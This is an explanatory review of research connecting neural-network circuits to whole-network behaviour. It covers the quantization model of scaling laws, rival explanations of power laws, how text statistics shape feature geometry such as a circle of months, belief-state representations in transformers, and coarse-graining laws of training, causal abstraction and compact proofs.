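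To test the role of demand, the researchers trained a network on 64 parity tasks of equal complexity, with frequencies proportional to 1/rank. The loss on each task fell abruptly, but the combined loss took 22.6 times as long to fall as the loss on a typical single task. The network tended to learn frequent tasks sooner, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. In four repeats the correlation was between −0.63 and −0.77. In two of these the researchers reassigned the frequencies among the tasks, which makes it unlikely that the frequent tasks just happened to be easy, but frequency clearly isn't the only influence.

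A task that needs two quanta should improve in two steps, and the theory predicts the loss between them. Suppose the target is 0 only when two hidden bits are both 1. A network that can compute neither bit can do no better than assign a probability of three-quarters to 1, which gives a loss of 0.81 bits. If it can compute one bit, then half the time that bit is 0 and the answer must be 1. The other half of the time, the answer is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the average loss is 0.5 bits. In one run, a task's loss stayed near 0.5 bits for thousands of steps after the network had learned one component, then fell sharply as it learned the other. Few accounts of learning predict the level of a plateau this exactly. But the researchers point out that matching the level doesn't prove the network computes the answer from those two parts.

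They also built tasks in parent–child pairs, where the child's answer combines the parent's answer with a new parity. When questions about the child were 1.1 times as frequent as questions about the parent, the network learned the child first in none of 96 cases. At twice the frequency it did so in 7 cases, and at five times in 73. So with enough examples of the harder task, a network can learn it without first learning its building block. Even when the network learned the parent first, it may not have used the parent to learn the child, since the child depends on more bits and would be harder to learn anyway. In a deeper hierarchy of 60 tasks, each extra level added only about 14% to the learning time once the researchers adjusted for frequency.

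### A power law from a tree of skills

The quantization model assumes that demand follows a power law, and Minniti and colleagues suggest how one might arise. Suppose each skill leads to two more specialised ones, each needed by 1/2.3 times as many examples as its parent. The number of skills doubles at every level while the demand for each falls by a factor of 2.3, so demand falls with rank k as k^−1.2, which means α = 0.2. A different kind of tree gives the same law if demand falls just as quickly relative to the growth in the number of skills.

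They built parity tasks arranged this way, with α set to 0.20, 0.25 and 0.34, and trained networks of ten widths on each. As the networks grew, the loss fell with fitted exponents of 0.20, 0.26 and 0.32, close to the α values. The results for data were less convincing. With α = 0.34, the exponent should have been 0.25, but it was 0.43 in the earlier half of the fitted range and 0.12 in the later half, so a single power law describes that curve poorly. Because the researchers chose the task frequencies, the experiment tests only the step from demand to loss, and it is still unknown whether the skills behind language form such a tree.

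### Recovering quanta from a trained network

In the parity experiments, Minniti and colleagues knew the skills in advance. To look for unknown skills, they trained a three-layer transformer to turn numerals into English, so that 346 becomes "three hundred forty six". The training set contained only 300 numbers of up to six digits. They estimated how much the updates to each layer at each stage of training improved each prediction. They then approximated these estimates as a sum of candidate quanta, each defined by a fixed set of predictions it improves and a curve showing when in training it improved them. This gave 13 candidates. Three developed almost immediately and the others mostly between steps 250 and 1,500, and rarer ones tended to develop later.

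They then fitted a smaller, sparser network around the candidates and compared it with the transformer on new numbers. The smaller network had 36% as many weights.

| Measure | Transformer | Recovered model |
|---|---|---|
| Next word correct, given the correct words so far | 93.1% | 86.3% |
| Whole number correct | 70.3% | 45.7% |

The two models chose the same next word 84.7% of the time. The gap is wider for whole-number accuracy because that score is all-or-nothing.

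The recovered model is a fair approximation of the transformer, but not a replacement for it. The 13 on-or-off candidates explained 45–53% of the variation in each layer's record, while the same number of unrestricted components explained 75–79%. Part of this gap arises because a quantum in this scheme can only improve a prediction, whereas about a fifth of the recorded effects were harmful. The rest comes from treating the network as a set of on-or-off units. Minniti and colleagues caution that the connections they found between quanta are not a unique circuit of the transformer, and that other training runs might yield different units.

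In a separate experiment, they wrote a short program for naming numbers, turned it into a network of quanta, and trained another transformer to match that network's intermediate results. The transformer got 94.7% of numbers exactly right, compared with 84.9% without this help. A good list of quanta can evidently improve training, but this doesn't show that an ordinary transformer would learn the same list on its own.

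### Abrupt changes beneath smooth curves

Other researchers have looked for sudden changes inside networks whose performance improves gradually. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) gave a small transformer four items with their labels and asked for the label of a fifth. The same item could have different labels in different hidden tasks, so the network had to infer the task from the examples. With one attention head per layer, accuracy rose in three jumps, to 30–40%, about 75% and 100%, and the attention patterns changed at each jump. The network first ignored the examples, then used only their labels, and finally matched each label to its item.

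The middle stage works because labels alone carry information. Suppose there are two tasks, eight items, and a different label for each item. The fifth item then has two possible labels. If one of them already belongs to another item in the prompt, the other must be correct. This happens with probability 4/7, which raises the best possible accuracy from 50% to 79%. Networks restricted to this strategy came very close to that accuracy.

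With two heads per layer, overall accuracy rose smoothly. One head continued to ignore the examples while the other learned to use them in full. Around step 30,000, this second head's attention still shifted to the labels-only pattern, but accuracy did not visibly jump. The smoothness comes from two mechanisms developing side by side on one problem, not from an average over thousands of skills. The evidence is attention patterns, which show where a head attends but not how much the network relies on that head.

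Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, divided up the loss itself. They first grouped examples whose losses fell at similar times. In a transformer learning to add three-digit numbers, this separated the digits of the answer but missed the skill of carrying a one. They then also split each change in loss according to the direction in which the weights had moved:

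change in loss on example x ≈ the sum over directions b of (slope of x's loss along b) × (movement along b)

They add a correction for curvature and choose the directions in which the overall loss curves most steeply. Along one of these directions, examples that need a carry formed a separate group.

Kangaslahti and colleagues found no clusters with a "hidden breakthrough" after the average loss had levelled off when they grouped by loss alone, but 35.5% of clusters had one when they also split by direction. However, they place a breakthrough wherever a curve accelerates most, and every curve, even a very gentle one, has such a point. The 35.5% therefore counts clusters that changed late, whether or not they changed abruptly.

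Their plots give more direct evidence of abruptness. In a 40-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia, the loss along certain directions changed suddenly for groups such as "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence, while the ordinary loss on those tokens stayed smooth. When the researchers grouped examples without splitting the loss by direction, they found breakthroughs only very early in training. So in this model the jumps appear within the loss on a single token, once contributions that normally offset one another are separated. Averaging over different tokens is therefore not enough to explain why the jumps are hidden, as the simplest version of the quantization model would suggest it is. But the model never moves in one direction alone, so a sudden change in the loss along that direction need not mean that the model suddenly gained a skill.

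A smooth loss curve can also accompany internal structure that develops gradually. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from a random process with three hidden states. Good predictions require an estimate of how probable each state is, and earlier work had found these estimates in the activations of trained transformers. Farrugia-Roberts measured how accurately a linear readout could recover them. After a brief early period, the readout error fell smoothly for about 30 million steps, roughly as a power law, and the excess loss fell with it. In the one run that continued to 100 million steps, the readout error later rose and began to level off. Farrugia-Roberts stresses that the link between readout error and loss is only a correlation in one small setting. The measurements were frequent enough to reveal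 a large jump, but none appeared.

### Other routes to a power law

Several explanations of scaling laws don't need discrete skills. Sharma and Kaplan proposed one based on the geometry of the data, in which a network approximates a smooth function over data that vary in d independent ways. If the network divides this space into N small regions, each region is about N^(−1/d) wide, and the error shrinks as a power of that width. Halving the width takes 2^d times as many regions, so the error falls slowly as the network grows when d is large. Bahri and colleagues extended the argument from network size to the amount of data.

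Another line of work begins with the hierarchical structure of language, in which words form phrases and phrases form sentences. Researchers who studied artificial grammars found that more data let a network make use of longer contexts. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, turned this finding into a numerical prediction for real text. They measured two exponents:

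- β describes how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, as n^−β.
- γ describes how quickly the uncertainty about the next token approaches its minimum as the context grows, as n^−γ.

A dataset of P tokens has random noise of about 1/√P in its correlations, so a network can detect a correlation at distance n only when P is larger than about n^(2β). The usable context therefore grows as P^(1/(2β)), and the excess loss falls as

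P^(−γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, β is 0.88 and γ is 0.325, so doubling the usable context takes about 3.4 times as much text and lowers the excess loss by about 20%. The predicted exponents, 0.185 for TinyStories and 0.141 for a set of Wikipedia articles, agreed well with the loss curves of transformers trained on those texts.

Cagnetta and colleagues fitted no parameters to the scaling curves, but their prediction doesn't come from the text alone. They estimated γ from the losses of trained language models, because nobody can count how often every long context occurs. Different architectures gave similar values of γ, which makes the reliance on trained models less worrying. The theory also assumes that a network quickly learns to use all the context within its reach, which was only a few tens of tokens in the experiments. It doesn't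 cover the effect of model size.

Liu and colleagues use superposition to explain why larger networks have lower loss. In their version of the toy model from Elhage's group, they controlled how many features the network stored. When it stored only the most frequent ones, the loss came from the features it left out, and fell as a power law only if the feature frequencies did. This is essentially the quantization model. When it stored all of them as overlapping directions, the loss came from interference. The squared overlap between many directions packed into m dimensions is about 1/m, so the loss fell as 1/m for a wide range of frequency distributions. In this case a wider network represents the same features with slightly less interference.

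Four families of language models seem to fit the second case. The overlaps between the directions they use for different output tokens shrink roughly as 1/m, and the part of the loss that depends on size falls with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. But the toy model has no transformer layers, and real models usually get deeper as they get wider, so some of the improvement may come from depth.

The loss can follow a power law even when the data doesn't. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained two-layer transformers to predict random walks on a graph of about 8,000 points, all visited about equally often. The loss still fell as a power law, with an exponent of about 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. A power law in the loss is therefore very weak evidence for quanta. Scaling laws for language are usually much shallower than these, so quanta may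 still play a part there.

### What could tell the explanations apart

| Explanation | What more resources provide | What sets the exponent | How a rare skill or feature improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quanta | More skills | How quickly demand falls with rank | Suddenly, past a threshold |
| Data geometry | Finer resolution | The number of dimensions of the data | Gradually |
| Text statistics | Longer usable context | How quickly correlations and uncertainty fall with distance | Once the relevant distance is within reach |
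| Strong superposition | Less interference | The geometry of packed directions | Gradually |

Some of these explanations are compatible. Cagnetta and colleagues address data, and Liu and colleagues address width, so they could both be right. A network might also extend its usable context by acquiring quanta. Where the explanations conflict, three kinds of observation would help decide between them.

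In the quantization model, if the exponent for model size is α, the exponents for data and training steps must both be α/(1+α). According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the model usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. A rival, which the paper calls the Domino model, keeps the discrete skills but changes how long each takes to learn. It predicts equal exponents for size and steps, which seems closer to published results. Barkeshli and colleagues trained small transformers on progressively simpler imitations of language, and the exponent for size changed steadily while the one for data stayed near 0.5. Under the quantization model, the two should have changed together. Further assumptions could reconcile the model with these results, for example that rarer quanta take up more weights, but each one makes the model harder to test.

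Repeated training runs could directly test whether skills are discrete. Michaud and colleagues suggest averaging a token's loss over many random seeds to see whether the sharp drops remain. But the average can be smooth even if every run has a jump, as in Zhao and colleagues' addition experiments, so the spread of results across runs is more informative. If a skill is discrete, few runs near the threshold should produce models that have only partly learned it.

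Researchers could also change how often skills occur in the training text. Under the quantization model, this should change the order of learning and, if it alters how demand falls with rank, the scaling exponent. Under strong superposition, the exponent for width should barely change unless the frequencies become very uneven. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the quanta model to argue that model size and unique data both limit how many skills a model learns, so the benefit of a larger model depends on how much unique text there is. But the quanta model alone doesn't determine the exact formula, so a good fit would be only modest evidence for the quanta model.

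The strongest test would be to predict an exponent before measuring it. As of April 2026, no theory could do this reliably in realistic settings, though Simon and colleagues credited Cagnetta and colleagues with progress. Their method used two statistics of the text and didn't require a list of skills or circuits. To do the same with the quanta picture, its supporters would need to measure how often a model uses each skill, accurately enough to calculate the exponent without looking at the scaling curve. The gradient clusters were a first attempt at this, but they were too uncertain to distinguish an exponent of 0.083 from one of 0.35. To make this a claim about circuits, researchers would also have to find the components behind each skill and show that removing them raises the loss on predictions that depend on that skill.

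## Can the statistics of the data predict which features form?

Cagnetta and colleagues calculated a scaling exponent from two statistics of the text. Other theorists have used text statistics to calculate how a network arranges its features. For example, several language models arrange the months in a circle, and theorists can derive such a circle from how often the names of the months appear near one another. Such derivations would let researchers predict a feature before they find it.

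### Four assumptions about features

Simon and colleagues list four assumptions that interpretability researchers rely on: that features are directions, are local, are sparse, and combine. They leave deriving these assumptions, or showing where they fail, to future theory.

If a feature is a direction in a network's activations, a weighted sum of the activations is enough to read it. To derive the assumption that features are directions, a theorist would have to show that gradient descent tends to produce this arrangement rather than others that predict equally well. The simplest form of the assumption, one direction per feature, fails for the months of the year when a network represents them as a circle, because a circle needs two directions. Csordás and colleagues also reported in 2024 that recurrent networks, which process one token at a time, can store sequences in a non-linear form.

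Locality means that features and circuits sit in particular components. A derivation of locality would have to explain why training concentrates a function in a few components when it could spread it over many. Training doesn't always concentrate functions this way. For example, eight heads in Pythia-1B's bracket circuit acted as backups for one another.

A sparse feature is active on only a small share of inputs. A theorist could start from the sparsity of the data, since most words and topics are rare. If two features are seldom active together, their directions in a network can overlap with little interference. The toy model of superposition works this way. But some quantities have a value on every input. In modular addition, every number has an angle, so the features that encode angles are not sparse.

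The last assumption is that networks build complex representations out of simpler, separate ones. One way to derive it would be to show that when the process that generates the data has separate parts, training produces a separate representation of each. Training does this on some artificial data, but representing the parts separately loses information if they remain correlated given all the tokens.

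### Why the months form a circle

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) shows that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) derives this shape for word embedding models such as word2vec. These simple models give each word a vector, which is a fixed list of numbers, and learn only from which words appear near each other.

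Let P(i) be the frequency of word i, and P(i, j) the frequency with which i and j appear close together. To a good approximation, training moves the vectors until their inner products match the table

M(i, j) = 2 · [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / [P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)]

as closely as the number of dimensions allows. Two words that appear together as often as chance would suggest get an entry of 0, and two that do so twice as often get 2/3. When there are fewer dimensions than words, the vectors keep the strongest patterns in the table.

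Karkada and colleagues then assume that the entry for two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year. January and February should go together about as much as June and July. Moving every month forward by one therefore leaves this part of the table unchanged, and the patterns that fit such a symmetry are waves. Up to a change of axes, the vector for month t is

[a₁ cos(2πt/12), a₁ sin(2πt/12), a₂ cos(4πt/12), a₂ sin(4πt/12), …]

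The first two numbers trace a circle as t runs from 1 to 12. The later ones add ripples. If the correlation falls exponentially with the time between two words, and there are many evenly spaced words, the strengths of the waves are

aₙ ∝ 1 / √(1 + (2πns)²)

where s is the fraction of a year over which the correlation falls by a factor of about 2.7. With s = 1/4, the second wave is 56% as strong as the first and the third is 39% as strong, so the circle dominates.

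Historical years don't repeat, so the theory predicts that they form an open, rippled curve. For US states, it predicts patterns that vary slowly across the map. It also explains why a linear readout can recover a date or location from a few components, since slow waves carry most of that information.

The predicted shapes matched word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a language model with two billion weights. Some deviations have clear causes. The embedding curve for years has kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers in unusual detail. Gemma splits years into single digits, so it represents 1735 and 1835 more similarly than the theory predicts. The strongest pattern in Gemma's representations of state names reflected how many tokens each name had, and the comparison excluded that pattern.

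The proof covers only word embeddings. For Gemma, the evidence is a resemblance between the predicted and observed shapes, without any experiment on its training data. Karkada and colleagues erased every correlation between one month and another from the table of statistics behind the word embeddings, yet 1,000-dimensional embeddings still put the months in a circle. Many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", vary with the seasons, and their correlations with the months are enough to restore the order. Ten strongly seasonal words were sufficient, but number words were not. Deleting the sentences that mention two months would therefore be a poor way to prevent the circle.

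### The same data, different geometry

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) also trace the circle to correlations, but show that the network's size and training matter too. They trained the same kind of network as the toy model of superposition to reconstruct which of 10,000 common words occur in a Wikipedia passage.

An overlap between two directions only adds noise when features are rare and unrelated, but with real words it can help. A passage that contains "December" is more likely to contain "Christmas", so the signal that leaks from one to the other is useful evidence. In 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles", the network reconstructed that word better from the whole passage than from the word alone.

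With 1,000 hidden dimensions, the months formed a circle. With more dimensions, the months' directions became perpendicular and the circle disappeared, while Roman numerals kept their ordered arrangement. Clusters of related words also faded in larger networks, but came back with weight decay. Weight decay favors the clusters because giving each of d words its own direction of length one takes a total squared weight of d, while keeping only the m strongest patterns of correlation takes m. For 10,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, that is a tenth as much. The geometry therefore depends on the width and the training rule as well as the statistics of the data. Prieto and colleagues tested this in these small networks, not in a language model.

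They also point out that a circle can form without correlated data. In modular addition, each pair of numbers occurs only once, so no two numbers appear together unusually often. The network forms circles because it needs sines and cosines to calculate the answer. Similarly, a network that learned to judge whether one US city lies north-west of another developed an internal map. A linear readout explained 98% of the variation in the coordinates of cities left out of its fitting. Someone who finds a circle in a language model therefore has to check whether its members occur together in the text before attributing the circle to correlations.

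### A circle the model doesn't add with

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion weights, works out which month comes six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. It doesn't rotate half a turn around a circle of months, although a circle looks ideal for this task.

The researchers could find a circle at the word "August" throughout the network. At the end of the question, the model combines the two inputs in layer 18, but the researchers could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22–25. When they copied activations from the month question into ordinary addition problems, the model tended to output 14 or, oddly, 114, and never a month. Even on month questions that the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, this procedure recovered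 the correct sum 63% of the time.

The same 28 neurons in layer 18 do most of the adding for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. Removing them cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in that MLP left it at 86%. These neurons use waves with periods suited to decimal numbers, such as 2, 5 and 10, rather than 12. A theory that predicts the circle of months from text would therefore describe the representation correctly but suggest the wrong circuit. How the model turns 14 into February is unknown.

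### Tracking a hidden state

Co-occurrence counts ignore word order, which a good predictor often needs. Another theory starts from the process that generates the data and describes what any predictor of that data would have to keep track of.

Take a machine with two hidden states, A and B. In state A it emits a 1 with probability 0.8, and in state B with probability 0.2. Otherwise it emits a 0. After each symbol it switches state with probability 0.1. An observer sees only the symbols, so the best they can do is maintain a belief, a probability for each hidden state. If η is the current belief, written as a row, the belief after seeing symbol x is

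η′ = ηT(x) / (sum of the entries of ηT(x))

where the entry of T(x) in row i and column j is the probability of emitting x and moving to state j when the machine is in state i. For a 1, the rows of T are (0.72, 0.08) and (0.02, 0.18).

Starting from (0.5, 0.5), a 1 gives (0.37, 0.13). Dividing by the sum, 0.5, gives (0.74, 0.26), so the observer now puts the probability of A at 74%. Two more symbols change it as follows:

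| Symbol seen | Probability of A before | Probability of A after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.55 |

If the same symbols arrive in the order 0, 1, 1, the final probability is 0.77. The observer therefore can't just count the ones.

A belief about two hidden states is a point on a line. A belief about three is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs that occur can form a fractal. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on a three-state process of this kind and looked for a linear map from its 64-dimensional activations to the correct beliefs. The map reproduced the fractal. It also worked on the 80% of inputs they had not used to fit it, and it failed when they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs. Farrugia-Roberts later tracked a similar readout during training.

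In that process and the two-state machine above, different beliefs give different predictions for the next symbol, so the representation of beliefs could be a by-product of predicting that symbol. Shai and colleagues therefore also used a process that emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between beliefs well (R² = 0.95) but distances between next-symbol predictions poorly (R² = 0.31). No pair of symbols in this process is correlated, so a theory based only on pairwise counts would predict that no features form.

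This second experiment also counts against locality, because the researchers could recover the beliefs only from all the layers together, not from any one layer. They had expected the final layer to lose some distinctions, since it needs only the information for the next prediction, but the theory doesn't specify how those distinctions are spread across the earlier layers.

The theory establishes which information an ideal predictor needs, but not that this information must be represented linearly. A transformer built by hand solves the three-bit task perfectly without a linear representation of the beliefs. Linearity must therefore come from training, which the theory doesn't include.

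Natural language is also much harder to test than these processes, which had three to five hidden states. The hidden states of language would outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream, so a model could represent beliefs about them only in compressed form, and nobody can calculate the true beliefs for comparison.

### Data with separate parts

Beliefs about a hidden process are easier to compress if the process has parts. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, combined five small processes, each with a three-dimensional hidden state. They gave every combination of outputs its own token, so the five parts were not visible in the tokens. A joint belief about all five processes takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, whereas five separate beliefs take 5 × 2 = 10. The activations of a transformer trained on these tokens settled into about 10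 dimensions, although it had room for more.

Keeping a separate belief about each part loses no information if the parts are independent given the observed tokens. Otherwise, it discards some correlations between the parts and makes predictions worse. Even then, the transformers tended to represent the parts separately early in training, and only gradually used more dimensions, which recovered the lost accuracy.

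Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues extended this to two agents that respond to each other's outputs in *Beliefs in feedback* (2026). They replaced the transformer's belief about one agent with the belief that a different history would have produced. The transformer's predictions then moved about 98% of the way to those of an ideal observer with the new belief, which shows that it uses this representation. But the intervention did not work for every process.

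Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any record of two streams of symbols could have come from two interacting agents. The fact that data can be divided into parts is therefore no evidence that a network will divide it that way. That depends on whether the division reduces the number of dimensions needed, and recording the agents' behaviour more coarsely can eliminate that reduction.

### From a belief to an attention pattern

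A belief update needs the previous belief, but an attention layer processes all positions at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what attention could do instead. It can treat each earlier symbol separately and add up the effects:

estimate = starting belief + the sum over earlier symbols of [belief given that symbol alone − starting belief]

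In the two-state machine, a single symbol moves the probability of A by 0.24, and this effect shrinks by 20% with each further step. Adding these effects to the baseline probability gives 0.61 after 1, 1, 0, fairly close to the correct 0.55. After 1, 1, 1 it gives 1.09, while the correct value is 0.86. Since a probability can't exceed 1, something after the attention layer has to correct the estimate.

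Piotrowski and colleagues found this division of labour in a one-layer transformer trained on the three-state process. After attention, the activations formed a different fractal from the true beliefs, but after the MLP they matched the beliefs. The theory also predicted that, in one experiment, the head's attention would fall to 55% of its previous value with each step back, whatever the symbols were, and that what it copied from each symbol would point towards a corner of the triangle. Both predictions closely matched the trained network. Here the data and the architecture together predict part of a circuit, which neither could do alone. But the equation covers only the attention, and it is derived from what a good predictor could do with attention, not from gradient descent.

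For the same reason, the belief-state theory doesn't predict when a representation will appear. In Ehrlich and colleagues' main experiment, recognisable beliefs emerged within a few hundred training steps and became nearly exact by step 50,000, but neither number came from the theory. Timing is easier to predict for word embeddings, because theorists can solve the training equations of models close to word2vec. For large language models, Karkada and colleagues cite evidence that the models learn pairwise correlations before more complex ones. This suggests that the circle of months should form before features that depend on several words in a particular order, but it doesn't give the number of steps for either.

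## What would a formal bridge have to contain?

A theory that predicts a circle of months, but not when it forms, is only part of a bridge from circuits to claims about whole networks. A complete bridge would need five parts:

1. defined microscopic variables, such as particular weights, features or heads, with a rule for finding them in any network of the same kind
2. a coarse-graining map that turns these variables into a few numbers
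3. a law by which those numbers evolve on their own, so that their present values determine their future ones
4. a link from the numbers to a measurable property of the whole network, such as its loss
5. error bounds, with a stated range of conditions in which they hold

Few results have all five. The order parameters of the copying head, for example, have a map and a link to the loss, but no law for how they change during training, because the theory describes the posterior. The law is the part most often missing, and even a network with two weights shows why it is hard to get right.

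### A network with two weights

Suppose a network multiplies its input x by a weight a and then by a weight b, so that its output is f = abx, and it has to learn to return x unchanged. If x² averages 1, the loss is

L = ½(1 − ab)²

The output depends only on the product s = ab, so s is the obvious macroscopic variable. The loss is a simple function of s, L = ½(1 − s)².

If the steps are very small, gradient descent changes the weights at the rates

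da/dt = (1 − ab)b  and  db/dt = (1 − ab)a

and the product therefore changes at the rate

ds/dt = (1 − s)(a² + b²)

This isn't yet a law for s, because the right-hand side still contains a and b separately. But if a and b are equal, a² + b² is just 2s, and

ds/dt = 2s(1 − s)

The future values of s now depend only on its current value. The ratio s/(1 − s) grows as e^(2t), so if s starts at 0.001, it reaches one half after ½ ln 999 = 3.45 units of time. The loss falls by only about 10% in the first two units, then by 93% of what remains in the next two.

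If the weights are unequal, this law gives the wrong answer:

| a at the start | b at the start | s at the start | Time until s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.001 | 3.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 2.90 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.60 |

All three networks start with the same outputs and the same loss, so no behavioural test could tell them apart. What s leaves out is the imbalance c = a² − b². Both a² and b² grow at the rate 2s(1 − s), so c never changes. Since (a² + b²)² = c² + 4s²,

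ds/dt = (1 − s)√(c² + 4s²)

and s and c together determine what happens next. A researcher who only ever trained networks with equal weights would never need c, and would have no warning that the law depended on it.

The law also holds only for small training steps without weight decay. Real training takes steps of a finite size η, and each step multiplies c by 1 − η²(1 − s)². With η = 0.01, c shrinks by at most 0.01% per step, and by about 0.4% over the whole run in the last row of the table. With much larger steps, c is no longer roughly constant. Weight decay also makes c shrink steadily, so the law would need an extra term to account for it.

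In a large network, it is hard to know whether a quantity like c is missing from the chosen set of numbers. One test is to train several networks that start with the same values for those numbers but differ in other ways. If the values then diverge during training, the set is incomplete.

### A law for competing circuits

The three-weight reduction of the induction head has a law of this type, but only for one recall task. Musat and colleagues later studied a wider class of tasks and described a surface that training never leaves once the weights are on it. For a two-layer transformer with one head per layer that has to complete a pair of tokens, the surface has 28 dimensions: four for the first layer's attention, 16 for the second's and eight for the output. Each dimension corresponds to a simple action, such as attending to the previous position. On the surface, these 28 numbers determine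 the average gradient, so how they change depends only on their current values.

In experiments, four of the numbers accounted for most of the growth. Three make up an induction head, and the fourth, δ, measures how strongly the network has memorised which token usually goes with which. When only these four could change, training followed nearly the same course as in an unrestricted network. This is good evidence that the four numbers leave out nothing important, at least on this task.

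The law also accounts for a delay. The network memorises common pairs first, and examples that it already gets right produce almost no gradient. Let r be the share of queries about rare tokens, which the network can't memorise, and v the share of common tokens that appear with an unusual partner. Once memorisation is strong, the gradient that builds the induction head falls to a fraction

r + (1 − r)v

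of its original size. With r = 0.1 and v = 0.2, that is 28%.

The error in this result is of the order of Ve^(−δ) + 1/V, where V is the vocabulary size. When V = 1,000, the first term is about 0.05 for δ = 10 but 6.7 for δ = 5, so the formula is useful only once memorisation is well advanced. The theorem doesn't give the constant that multiplies these terms, so it shows when the error becomes small but gives no numerical bound.

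This work comes closer than any other to having all five parts, but its scope is limited. The proof uses gradients averaged over all possible data, perpendicular token representations and fixed value matrices, and the whole-network property it explains is performance on an artificial task.

### From a network to an algorithm

Most circuit research looks for a simple algorithm that describes a trained network, not for a law of training. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines when such a description is faithful.

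In one example, Geiger and colleagues use a task with two pairs of shapes, where the answer is true if both pairs match or if neither does. A simple algorithm compares the shapes within each pair and then checks whether the two results agree. They built a small network by hand that works this way, with four neurons for the first comparison and four others for the second.

An alignment connects a neural network to an algorithm. It assigns a group of neurons to each variable in the algorithm and translates the neurons' activity into that variable's values. Every alignment is a coarse-graining map, because it provably consists of three operations: leaving out some neurons, merging others into groups, and merging different levels of activity into a single value.

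Researchers test an alignment by making equivalent changes to the network and the algorithm and comparing their answers. Suppose the network receives two triangles, followed by a triangle and a square. Only the first pair matches, so the answer is false. The researcher runs the network on another input, whose first pair is a square and a pentagon, and copies the activity of the four neurons for the first comparison into the original run. The equivalent change in the algorithm sets the first comparison to false. Neither pair then counts as matching, so the algorithm's answer becomes true. If the description is faithful, the network's answer must also change to true.

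In general, the requirement is

translation of (network after an intervention) = algorithm after the matching intervention

for every intervention the alignment covers. The method also works for features spread over many neurons. The researcher rotates the activations so that each feature has its own axis, copies the value along that axis, and rotates back.

Trained networks rarely meet the requirement exactly, so researchers usually report the share of matching interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. They can also measure the average size of the error. For example, Geiger and colleagues consider an algorithm that can add only multiples of ten as a description of ordinary addition. Rounding 17 and 25 down gives 10 + 20 = 30, but their true sum, 42, rounds down to 40. The algorithm's answer is 10 too low for 45 of the 100 combinations of final digits,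 so its average error is 4.5.

An average like this depends on which interventions the researcher samples, and it doesn't limit the error on any others. The usual alignment also covers only activity that some input produces. A network can also pass the test for more than one algorithm. Even a lookup table that maps each input to the network's output passes.

Geiger and colleagues apply causal abstraction to networks with fixed weights, but a law of training must meet a very similar condition. In the two-weight network, updating the weights and then calculating s must give the same result as calculating s and then updating it with the law. This holds only when the weights are equal. In principle, researchers could therefore extend causal abstraction to training by treating the weights as variables and the update rule as the mechanism that changes them.

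### Turning an explanation into a proof

Another way to judge an explanation is by what it helps to prove. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it and copies what it attends to, so the network usually outputs the largest number.

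They then wrote programs that compute a lower bound on a network's accuracy from its weights, and proved that the bound is correct for any weights. They measured the length of a proof by the amount of computation.

The simplest program tries all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network. A shorter proof uses the network's structure. If the network is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the more varied sequences made from the same numbers, so the program checks far fewer cases. The shortest proofs use the whole explanation. Because larger numbers attract much more attention, the program can treat sufficiently small numbers as a group and assume the head copies whichever of them would do the most harm.

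| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Group the small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Group the small numbers, with a cruder way of adding errors | 2 million | 34.9% |

The networks' true accuracy is 99.9% in every row. The bound falls because shorter proofs leave more of the calculation unchecked, and the researchers have to assume the worst case for those parts.

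The last two rows show how much this assumption can weaken the bound. Suppose a score is the sum of y and −y, where y can be anything from 0 to 10. The sum is always 0, but minimizing each term separately gives 0 for the first and −10 for the second, and no single value of y produces a total of −10. Gross and colleagues reduced this kind of error by separating out the average effect of the variable that two terms share, which doubled the bound.

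Errors also accumulate from one matrix to the next. The table that determines how much attention each number attracts is a product of several matrices. Its main pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one, so replacing the table with that pattern changes little. But when the researchers simplified each matrix separately and allowed for the worst way the small errors could combine, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the proof worthless.

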